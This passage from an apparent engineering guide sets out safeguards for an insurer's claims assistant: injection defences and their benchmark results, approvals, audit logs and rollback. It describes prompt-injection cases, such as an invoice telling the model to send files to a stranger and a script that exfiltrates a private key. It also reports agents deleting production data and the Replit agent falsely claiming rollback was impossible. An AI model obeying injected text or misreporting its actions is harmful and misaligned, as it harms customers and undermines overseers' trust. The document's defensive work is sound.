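CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates planning from reading untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes it as a Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and can use tools, while a second reads untrusted text and has no tools. The planning model writes its plan as a short program before the second model reads any untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the program uses a restricted form of Python, and that CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the data against a policy before every tool call.

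Suppose a handler asks the assistant to pay the amount on a plumber's invoice. The program would read the invoice, extract the amount, check the policy and pay the claimant. If the invoice contains an instruction to send the claim file to a stranger, the second model might repeat it, but the program has no step for sending files. If the invoice gives a new bank account, the account number is labelled with its source, and a rule can forbid payments to accounts that appear only in incoming documents. A false amount is harder to stop, because the program is supposed to take the amount from the invoice.

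Fixing the plan in advance makes CaMeL secure but inflexible. An agent's next step often depends on what it reads. For example, a letter may refer to an earlier claim that the agent then has to find. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to groups of agents, where an instruction hidden in one agent's data can reach another agent.

### Rules for each tool call: Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's permissions change during a task. Software checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, starting with the prohibitions, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

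Progent checks those changes with a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver searches for a tool call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If it finds none, the new rules are at least as strict and Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise, the new rules need approval.

For example, the current rule might allow payments of up to 320 euros to the claimant's verified account. Lowering the limit to 300 euros would not need approval, but lowering it to 100 euros while allowing payment to any account would, because the agent could then send money to a stranger, which the current rule forbids.

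Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while some of the data they read contains malicious instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. With the initial rules alone, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

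The test assumed, as a deliberate worst case, that the approver accepted every request. The 1.0% therefore shows that the model writing the rules seldom proposed the permission an attacker needed. It doesn't measure Progent's formal guarantee that permissions never grow without approval.

### Holding an action until more is known: KAIROS

Both designs have to allow or refuse an action as soon as the agent requests it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) can also postpone the decision. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and inspects everything that leaves the machine. A written policy settles the clear cases, and KAIROS holds the others while the agent keeps working. It keeps uncertain file changes in a copy that only the agent can see. It can also delay a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply, if the agent doesn't need the real one.

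In one example, a coding agent follows a setup guide from the internet and installs a script that runs whenever the agent saves work to the code repository. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so KAIROS holds the change for a second model to judge. When the agent later saves its work, the script tries to send a private key to an outsider. The policy blocks that request, and the second model uses this evidence to discard the script. The checks add one to two milliseconds to each operation.

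Hempel and colleagues compared the designs on AgentDojo. The figures for CaMeL and Progent come from the first of the three agent models they tested.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| KAIROS, refusing every uncertain action | No measurable difference from full KAIROS | 42.7% |
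| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

CaMeL was the most secure but completed fewer than half as many tasks as an unprotected agent. KAIROS offered the best compromise, and it completed about twice as many tasks when it could hold uncertain actions as when it had to refuse them all. However, KAIROS's inventors ran these tests, and results for the same defence vary a lot from test to test. Progent let through 1.0% of attacks in its own inventors' test and 11.5% in the KAIROS test. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), Progent with hand-written rules blocked every attack, as did the rival design that the paper proposes.

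This depends partly on who writes the rules and when. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) found that policies fixed in advance stopped every standard attack and moderately reduced task completion on three of AgentDojo's four task sets. When a model chose the policy and attackers adapted to the defence, the attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios. People also make mistakes when they write rules by hand, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out about Progent.

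Attacks can also cause harm when a benchmark reports that none succeeded. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. On the banking tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero with one agent model and from 44.1% to zero with another. But some malicious instructions still diverted payments to payees the user already knew, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks. The insurer's rule should therefore tie each payment to the account verified for that claim. If the rule allowed any account on file, a fraudulent letter could cause one customer's money to be sent to another customer.

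None of these benchmarks reproduces the PocketOS deletion, which happened without an attacker. Progent's rules could have blocked it only if they covered what the agent typed into the command line. Hempel and colleagues note that defences applied to declared tools miss scripts that the agent writes and runs itself. KAIROS would have detected the request leaving the machine, but would have stopped the deletion only if the policy or the second model had flagged it as dangerous. A token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the deletion however the agent sent the command.

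The insurer's assistant has a few well-defined tools and doesn't need to run commands, so fixed rules should reduce its task completion less than they do for the agents in AgentDojo. The insurer can leave the more elaborate designs to companies whose agents do open-ended work.

### Human approval

After the deletion, Crane called for confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a text message or an email to a person. Requiring the word "delete" to be typed would not have helped, because the agent could type it, so the approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use.

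A person can still approve the wrong action. The PocketOS agent had apparently identified the volume as a staging volume, and if it had asked to delete one, an engineer might well have agreed. Asking for approval would have helped only if Railway's software had added that a production service was using the volume. Likewise, the insurer's payment service should show approvers the amount, the account holder and the earlier payments from its own records, not the assistant's summary of them.

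People also approve requests without reading them. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app on their phone. An insurer's approver is trained and accountable, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but the situation is similar because in both cases a familiar screen interrupts someone in the middle of a task, and nearly every request is harmless.

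Asking people for approval less often helps. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval. Suppose the insurer makes 600 payments a day and an approver spends two minutes on each. Approving them all would take 20 hours a day, and the approvers would soon approve payments without checking them. If software settled the routine payments and sent 6% to a person, those 36 requests would take 72 minutes.

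The insurer can test whether its approvers read what they approve. Each month it could insert 20 fake payment requests that anyone who read them would refuse, for example because the account belongs to someone else. It would block these payments even if an approver accepted them. If approvers accept three, the estimated error rate is 15%, but with only 20 tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Several months of results would narrow this range.

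A safeguard that fails 15% of the time is still a useful addition to the payment service's limits, but it can't replace them. If nobody answers an approval request within the ten minutes that the payment permission lasts, the service should refuse the payment and leave the claim in the handler's queue.

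## The AMD analysis of Claude Code sessions: what a customer's own logs can show

Tool limits and approvals cap the damage an agent can do, but a company needs records to see whether the agent's work is getting worse, and why. The best-known case of a customer using its own records to challenge a provider concerns Claude Code. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo filed a complaint on the tool's public GitHub page on 2 April 2026. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes how readers linked the GitHub account to her. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

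*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files, in which Claude Code saves its conversations, and 234,760 tool calls. The data came from one heavy user, Ben Vanik, who ran dozens of agents at once on graphics drivers and other low-level software, although news reports treated it as AMD's. Vanik had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse his logs from 30 January to 1 April and write the text.

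### What changed in the logs

A log of tool calls shows how a model worked as well as what it produced. In Vanik's early sessions, the model usually read a file, related files and tests before it changed anything, but in later sessions it read much less.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
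| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are good measures because software can count them without relying on anyone's opinion. But the baseline period has little data. It had 72 edits without a recent read, and if those were 6.2% of the total, it had only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each later period. Reads per edit were also already falling during the baseline, from 21.8 in the first few days to 5.2 in the week of 9 February.

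The work also changed, as Vanik went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. One reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suggested that agents adding code so quickly might have left a codebase that no model could easily maintain. Laurenzo's post could not rule this out, because nobody had run the same tasks in both months.

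Some of the other figures are unreliable. Vanik wrote a script that stopped the model from ending its turn when its message contained phrases such as "should I continue?" The script reportedly intervened 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after an incident, so the earlier zero means little unless he also searched the old logs for the same phrases. The total of 173 also matches neither breakdown, since the interventions add up to 149 by type and 176 by date.

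The analysis also reports 80 times as many API requests in March as in February, with about the same number of user prompts. February's request count can't be complete, because there were 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests, and every prompt needs at least one request.

### Estimating reasoning from its signature

The central claim was that Anthropic had cut the amount of reasoning the model did before acting. Vanik's logs contained this reasoning as text until 4 March, when it began to disappear. From 12 March, none was left. Each block of reasoning still had a signature, a string of characters that tended to be longer when the text was longer. Across 7,146 blocks with both text and a signature, the correlation between the two lengths was 0.971, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

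Vanik used the signatures to estimate the length of the missing text. His median estimate fell from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to about 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. He couldn't check whether the relationship between signatures and text length still held once the text was hidden. The estimates undermine the claim that quality fell when the text was hidden, because most of the estimated drop came before Anthropic hid any of it.

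The evidence that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy is weaker still. After 8 March, the highest median signature length for any hour of the day was 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times before. But the highest median, for 1 a.m., came from 13 blocks, and the next highest, for 6 a.m., came from 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again about 2.6.

### Which inferences Anthropic supported

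Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on 6 April and copied his answer to the Hacker News thread *Issue*. He said the March change hid the reasoning from users without reducing it, and that the missing text had probably skewed the analysis. He also named two changes that could have affected how much the model reasoned: the lower default effort in early March, and a feature released with Opus 4.6 on 9 February that let the model decide how long to reason.

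In a second reply, bcherny examined five sessions from another user, who had set effort to high. The model had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suspected that the February feature sometimes allocated too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. The user did so and still reported poor results.

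Anthropic's fuller account of 23 April confirmed that Claude Code had got worse and that two of the three causes involved reasoning: the lower default effort and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning. This supports Laurenzo's main complaint. It doesn't fully explain Vanik's logs, because he wrote in the thread that he used maximum effort and had switched off the February feature. If he had done so throughout, neither of the changes Cherny named would explain what Vanik saw.

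The deletion bug began on 26 March, near the end of the data. Anthropic also says a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. If the same change hid the text in Vanik's logs, it may have protected many of his sessions from the bug.

The account does not support the claim that the decline began in February, because the earliest fault it lists dates from 4 March. It also does not support the claim of rationing. Anthropic says the API and the software that runs the model were unaffected, and in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) it denied that the effort change was related to limited computing capacity. The February drop remains unexplained. The reasoning baseline ended the day before the February feature arrived, so the change of model, the new feature and Vanik's growing workload could all have contributed.

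Few other users could have checked their own sessions. Vanik wrote that Claude Code deletes session logs after 20 days by default and that Claude had deleted most of his January logs. An insurer should send its records to storage that the assistant cannot change, and keep them long enough to compare one release with the next.

### One record from the claims assistant

Vanik's analysis would have been stronger if it had compared sessions by model and effort setting. The insurer can make such comparisons if it stores both with every request. If the assistant pays 320 euros for a burst pipe, the record might look like this.

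| Part of the record | Sample entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48213; 3 December 2026, 10:14:07 | Puts events in order; a missing number reveals a lost record |
| User and agent | Handler H-207; assistant CA-1 | Separates the handler's actions from the assistant's |
| Release manifest | Release 31 | Identifies the instructions, index, tools and contract in force |
| Model requested and model that answered | Claude Sonnet 5.5; Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Reveals a fallback if they differ |
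| Settings | Reasoning effort: high | Reveals a changed default |
| Documents retrieved | Policy wording of 1 March 2026, clause 4.2; plumber's invoice, page 1 | Shows what the model had to go on |
| Tool call | Pay 320 euros on claim 8841 to the verified account | Shows exactly what the model requested |
| Result | Paid; bank reference 77120 | Shows what actually happened |
| Approval | None required; total paid on claim: 320 euros | Shows who accepted the risk, or why nobody had to |
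| Contract checks | R1 to R4 passed; R5 open until the letter goes out | Records breaches and unfinished duties |
| Hash of the previous record | 9f2c… | Helps reveal later changes |

The company also needs to log refused actions, such as a second payment that rule R1 blocks, and the name of anyone who later approves the payment. The release number is useful only if nobody can edit release 31 after it is approved.

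### A common format: OpenTelemetry

Harnesses, gateways and monitoring tools often come from different companies, so they need common names for these fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a widely used format for reporting what software does. The format records each operation as a span with a start, an end and named fields. One handler's question might produce a span for the document search, another for the model call and a third for the payment, all linked into a trace.

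OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model requested (gen_ai.request.model) and the model that generated the response (gen_ai.response.model). It warns that the provider named in a span may not be the one that ran the model, because many services accept requests in another company's format. The two model fields and the server's address can help identify the actual provider.

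The conventions now cover much of the sample record. Greptime (2026) lists the additions by version: details of tool calls in 1.38, the Model Context Protocol in 1.39, retrieval in 1.40 and reasoning tokens in 1.41. The reasoning-token field matters for disputes like Laurenzo's. Her post's supporting analysis included a call for Anthropic to report how many reasoning tokens each request used, even if the text stayed hidden. That number can now be recorded in a standard field, but only the provider can supply it.

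The standard is unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked "Development". It had made no official release there by 21 August. Names can change between versions: gen_ai.provider.name replaced gen_ai.system in version 1.37, so a search for the old name would miss newer records. The insurer should store the conventions' version with each record.

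The insurer also has to check what its tools leave out. According to OpenObserve, they record the text of prompts and answers only if the customer switches this on, because the text often contains personal data. OpenTelemetry's example for retrieved documents lists only an identifier and a relevance score for each one. If someone later edits the policy wording, the identifier won't show which text the model received, so the insurer should add a version number. It can record the release manifest and approvals in custom fields. Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure speed, but an audit log needs to include every payment.

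### Replays, hidden reasoning and explanations

With a complete record, the insurer can send the same input to the model again, but chance or a change to the provider's servers may produce a different answer. Suppose the assistant wrongly refused a claim, and the model refuses that input 5% of the time. A single replay has a 95% chance of not reproducing the refusal. Twenty replays have about a 64% chance of reproducing it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the insurer would need 59 for a 95% chance. During a replay, the harness has to return the recorded tool results, because a live payment tool would pay the claim again. The insurer can no longer replay the input once the provider retires the model.

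Ordinary code is easier to investigate. If the insurer runs rule R1 again with the recorded amounts and the same version of the code, it should get the same result every time. It can then tell whether the payment check worked, even if it can't tell why the model requested the payment.

The log may not contain the model's reasoning. Vanik found no reasoning text in the data arriving from Anthropic. That fits his theory that the model was reasoning less, but it fits Cherny's explanation equally well, since a provider can run the reasoning without sending it. Some providers send a summary instead. Cherny wrote that hiding the reasoning meant Claude Code didn't have to produce these summaries, so even the older reasoning text in users' logs may have been a summary.

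Asking the model afterwards doesn't fill the gap. As with the PocketOS agent's "confession", the model writes a plausible explanation from the text it is given. Vanik's analysis counts the times Claude admitted poor work, with remarks such as "That was lazy and wrong". It calls these admissions unprompted, but they came after the user had pointed out the mistake, and a model that tends to agree with users might say the same about good work. In the closing note, Claude blames its errors on a lack of reasoning but concedes that it can't tell how deeply it is reasoning. The counts of reads and edits are better evidence, because anyone with the logs could recount them.

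### Making changes to the log visible

A log is also weak evidence if the people or programs it describes can rewrite it. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from data. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible.

In a hash chain, each log record contains a hash of the whole previous record, including the hash stored in it. If someone changes the payment in record 48213 from 320 to 230 euros, the record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 48214. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash.

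Someone who controls the entire log can do that, or cut off the most recent records. The insurer should therefore send the latest hash at regular intervals to a separate system run by different staff. At 5,000 records a day and one hash an hour, an intruder could rewrite only about the last 208 records without contradicting a hash stored elsewhere. The method reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, so the insurer also needs backups. It can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it.

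### Full records and personal data

A fuller log is more sensitive, because a record of everything the assistant read will include medical reports, bank details and private letters. If engineers can search it freely, they can bypass the access rights that the insurer enforces in retrieval.

Full records can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files that Copilot's records show it opened while answering a question, even if it looked at them only briefly.

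The insurer can reduce the conflict by splitting the record. The main log would hold the release, model, settings, tool name, amount and outcome. The full text would go into a separate encrypted store with a different key for each claim, and the log would hold a hash of the encrypted text. When the insurer has to erase the text, it destroys the key, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the hash chain intact. Hashing the readable text would be less safe, because an outsider could guess a short entry such as a name or a diagnosis, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

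The remaining fields may still identify someone, since a claim number can be traced to a claimant. Erasing the text also makes it impossible to replay the case, so the insurer has to decide how long it may need to investigate a claim, within any legal retention periods.

### The Copilot audit log that left out file names

None of these protections helps if the software never records the event. Microsoft says it logs activity in Microsoft 365 Copilot automatically for customers who have auditing enabled. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on the audit log when he happened to notice that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that a user could also cause the omission deliberately.

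If a company investigating a leak searched the log for everyone who had opened a confidential file, the result would be incomplete, with nothing to show that a name was missing. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes no reports of direct harm, though such harm would be hard to find in the faulty log.

Microsoft told Korman that it would complete the fix on 17 August, and he published his findings after that. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but told him it had no plans to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem publicly in August 2024, a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repaired service and confirmed that the log now named the files, but the fix does not restore the missing entries.

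A later case shows why one successful test isn't enough. In August 2025 the monitoring company Datadog found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log four kinds of administrative change that its documentation listed, including changes to an agent's sign-in requirements and logging. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four by October, but Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that two later stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

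The insurer can test for such gaps by having a test account perform a known set of actions every week, varying the wording of the requests. Knowles waited 24 hours before treating an entry as missing, because log entries can arrive late. For its own assistant, the insurer can compare the log with records that other systems keep. If the bank made 600 payments on Tuesday and the log contains 598, two are missing, even if the hash chain is intact.

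## Stratus and other undo systems: reversing an agent's actions or a release

With a complete log, the insurer can work out which release made a mistake and what else it did. Suppose release 32 of the claims assistant goes live on a Monday, and on Thursday morning handlers notice that it has been paying for slow leaks, which the policy excludes. If 2% of its 600 daily payments were wrong, it wrongly paid 36 claimants in those three days. Returning to release 31 should stop the wrong payments, but recovering the money already paid is a separate job.

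Few researchers have worked on the second job. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, were even rarer.

### Three kinds of action

How much the insurer can undo depends on the action.

| Kind of action | Insurer example | What remains afterwards |
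|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The assistant overwrites a draft decision, and the insurer restores the old draft from a snapshot | Nothing, if only staff saw the draft |
| Compensable | The assistant pays a claim by mistake, and the insurer asks for the money back | The claimant had the money for a while, and may refuse to return it or have spent it |
| Irreversible | The assistant emails a medical report to the wrong person, who reads it | The reader knows what it contains |

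The idea of compensation comes from 1980s database research, which divided long jobs into steps and paired each with a compensating step. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that compensation is a new action that doesn't erase the original and has its own permissions and ways of failing.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A draft letter in the claim file can meet all three, but once the claimant has received the letter, restoring the file no longer undoes the action.

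Restoring even a perfect snapshot can delete work done after it was taken. If the assistant rewrites a draft at 10:00 and a handler adds a paragraph at 10:20, restoring the 9:59 version also deletes the handler's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with test files. A merge that compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current file kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

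Actions can also be hard to classify. The pair labelled 536 tools with AI assistance and put 115 of the 203 that can change something in their most severe class. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. The insurer should therefore classify its own few tools by hand and treat any unclassified tool as irreversible.

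### How Stratus undoes a failed repair

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services without waiting for an engineer. Separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo failed attempts. An attempted repair must not leave the system worse than before, a rule the researchers call transactional no-regression.

To apply the rule, Stratus measures "worse" with a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. A total outage counts as infinitely severe. Stratus records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands and calculates the score again. It keeps the changes if the score has not risen and otherwise undoes them all.

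In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, a bad software image raises the score from 15 to 30, so Stratus restores the original state, with a score of 15. Because Stratus undoes any attempt that ends with a higher score, no series of attempts can end above the starting score.

This guarantee covers only the moments between attempts, so customers are still affected while the score is at 30. The rule also accepts a repair that leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't ensure progress. The guarantee also depends on what the score counts. If a repair made the insurer's assistant refuse valid claims without setting off an alert, Stratus would keep it.

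Stratus undoes a repair attempt using a stack, a list that software works through from the newest entry to the oldest. Each entry holds the earlier state of something the repair agent changed. The undo agent restores these states mechanically, so a setting that the repair changed twice ends at its original value. This suits Kubernetes, common software for running cloud applications, because Kubernetes takes a description of the desired state and adjusts the system to match it.

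Stratus rejects commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Railway similarly keeps deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and each attempt is short. Exact undo is the hardest to ensure, and Chen and colleagues concede that it remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems. If a repair restarted the insurer's payment service and the service then sent 50 queued payments, Stratus could restore the settings but could not get the money back.

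### Results with and without undo

The team tested Stratus with GPT-4o on repair problems from two benchmarks, then removed undo and retries to see how much each contributed.

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab (13 problems solved) | ITBench (18 problems solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 50% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

Stratus solved nine of 13 AIOpsLab problems with undo and three without it. Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last failed attempt had left behind. But 13 problems is a small sample, and other settings also affected the result. Raising the model's temperature from 0 to 0.8 cut the success rate to 33.3%, even with undo on.

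Undo made no difference on ITBench, largely because of a flaw in the benchmark. In eight problems, Stratus could clear the alert by restarting the affected software, which removed the artificial fault. A real misconfiguration would usually remain after a restart. The ITBench results are therefore weak evidence for or against undo.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested Stratus with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 90 problems. It repaired 78.5% of the failures, the best result of any agent, which they credit to undo and retry. But they didn't run it without undo, and some of them had helped to build Stratus. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, its success rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code with the same model stayed at about 76%. Undo limits the damage from a wrong repair, but the agent still has to find the right fault, and the agents tended to pursue the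 first plausible anomaly they found.

All of these results come from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), which maps research on cloud reliability, found only one study with production evidence for agent applications, not counting agents that operate clouds.

### Who should work out the undo step

GoEX, an earlier system, relied more heavily on the model. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people find it easier to judge a result than to check code in advance, so the system lets an agent act and then lets the user keep or undo the result. Where undo is impossible, it limits the damage by restricting what the agent can reach.

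For web services, developers can supply the matching undo for each action, or a language model can write one. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a generated undo is not guaranteed to work. For databases, GoEx can generate a reversing command or hold the database transaction open until the user accepts the change. Holding it open guarantees a clean reversal but can keep other users waiting.

A generated reversal can look right but change records the assistant never touched. Suppose the assistant changes 30 pending claims to "closed". Changing all closed claims back to "pending" would also reopen those that staff had closed properly. With a saved list of the 30 claims, the reversal can be limited to them.

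*SagaLLM*, a 2025 system for groups of agents, also has a model prepare compensating steps. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM works out these steps when it builds the workflow, whereas Stratus keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on others and the context needed to reverse them. The insurer can restore a draft from a snapshot, but to recover a payment it needs both kinds of information, because its plan must specify whom to contact and which later steps relied on the payment.

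An agent that has made a mistake is a poor judge of whether the mistake can be fixed. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. In another case, Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder, then lost the user's files by moving them as if the folder existed. It couldn't reverse the moves because it was still wrong about what was on the disk. The insurer's recovery tools should therefore work with the assistant switched off.

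### Holding actions back until the task is complete

A compensating action can't unsend an email, so several newer systems delay actions of this kind. They borrow the idea of a database transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or are all cancelled. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the term to an agent's whole task, which takes effect only if it meets its conditions.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer runs reversible actions immediately, but holds irreversible ones and reports them to the agent as queued. It releases the held actions if the task succeeds. If the task fails, it discards them and compensates for the completed actions in reverse order.

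The insurer's assistant might reserve 320 euros in the claims budget and prepare a letter announcing the payment. If a later check shows that the policy had lapsed, the software cancels the reservation and discards the unsent letter.

Atomix sent no emails in 500 trials where none should have gone out. A system that relied on compensation alone sent 400, and one without protection sent all 500. Atomix also delivered all 500 legitimate emails. But when Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out.

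Delaying two irreversible actions can't ensure that either both happen or neither does. If the payment goes through and the letter then fails, the software has to report a half-finished task. The insurer should release the payment first, because a missing letter is easier to correct than a letter about money that never arrived.

Cordon, another transactional system, also checks how an agent's steps combine. It makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. This can catch an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and posts the summary to a chat channel, even though each step looks normal. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Cordon* that the system stopped all 45 risky workflows before they took effect, compared with 14 for stand-ins based on existing defences. They built those workflows around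 the risks Cordon was designed for, so the rate could well be lower on other tasks.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Sometimes the insurer can't tell whether there is anything to undo. The bank makes a payment, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the assistant receives only an error. If it retries the request, the bank may pay twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 workflows with two small open-weight models. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53% of trials. The rate was 60% in trials with a subscription payment and 35% in those with a bank transfer.

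The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that stays the same on every attempt so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. Keys eliminated the duplicates in both payment workflows, but in five workflows where the service ignored the key, retrying duplicated the action every time. The insurer therefore has to confirm that its bank honours these keys, and for how long.

Zhu and colleagues point out that checking the account first may show no payment even though the original request is still in progress. The software may have to wait, or pass the case to someone with the authority to resolve it. Recovering money needs the same care, because a repeated recovery request could debit the claimant twice.

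### Restoring a whole release

The other job, returning to release 31, involves more than changing the model's name in a settings file, because release 32 may also have changed everything around the model.

| Part of the release | What can go wrong if only the model goes back | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The old model misreads wording written for the new one | Restore release 31's instructions |
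| Document index | The new index uses different vectors, which the old search software can't match | Keep the old index running and up to date |
| Tool definitions | The new payment tool expects cents, so the old request for "320" pays 3.20 euros | Restore each tool's description and code together |
| Stored memory | A note from release 32 states that the policy covers slow leaks | Set aside everything release 32 wrote until staff have checked it |
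| Conversations in progress | The old model continues from the new one's mistakes | Start again from the claim file |

Restoring an agent's memory needs particular care because the memory may have its own search index. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that restores memory to an earlier version but updates any such index only on a best-effort basis, so the assistant could still retrieve a note that the insurer thought it had removed.

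Restarting a conversation also discards useful information about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its environment together, but keeps a record of the earlier attempt. The insurer's staff could similarly attach a short note that release 32 had misjudged the claim.

Some data must stay current when a company rolls back a release. If the insurer restored Monday's payment database along with Monday's software, it would erase Tuesday's payments, and rule R1 would let the assistant pay those claims again. The rollback also should not restore old access rights or policy wordings that the company has since replaced. The release manifest should therefore list the software and settings to restore and leave out live business records.

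On Thursday morning, the insurer would first suspend automatic payments and cancel any still in the queue. It would then direct new requests to release 31 and hand unfinished claims to staff. After running a few test claims, it could turn payments back on. If it has kept release 31 running alongside the newer release, the switch might take minutes, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours.

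The log then lists everything release 32 did. Staff can restore drafts that nobody has edited since, correct misleading letters and decide which of the 36 payments to pursue. They may choose not to recover some because a claimant spent the money in good faith or recovery would cost more than it brought in.

### When to roll back, and who decides

The insurer should set its triggers before the release goes live. A single event should be enough if it shows a hard limit has failed, such as a payment to an unverified account or one customer's medical file in another's letter. The first response can be automatic, because suspending payments does little harm if the alarm is false.

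A gradual decline needs a statistical trigger. Suppose handlers check 500 drafts a day and normally overturn 6% of them, or 30. An alarm set at 46 overturned drafts a day would go off by chance less than once a year. If the true rate doubled to 12%, the alarm would have about a 98% chance of going off on the first day. If the rate rose only to 8%, the chance would be about 18% on any one day. A second threshold, 186 overturned drafts in five working days, would catch that smaller rise about 86% of the time.

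Rolling back should need less authority than releasing, because release 31 has already passed the approval gate and the insurer makes another 12 wrong payments each day the rollback is delayed. The manager on duty should be able to order the rollback alone, including at weekends. Returning to release 32 after a fix should require passing the full approval gate again.

Reversing the agent's actions needs different authority, because a recovery request affects a customer who may dispute it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy permitting an action should also authorise a compensating action in advance, and that actions with no compensating action should need explicit permission. That works for cancelling a reservation, but if money is already in a customer's account, the policy can set out the steps and a person should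 decide whether to take them.

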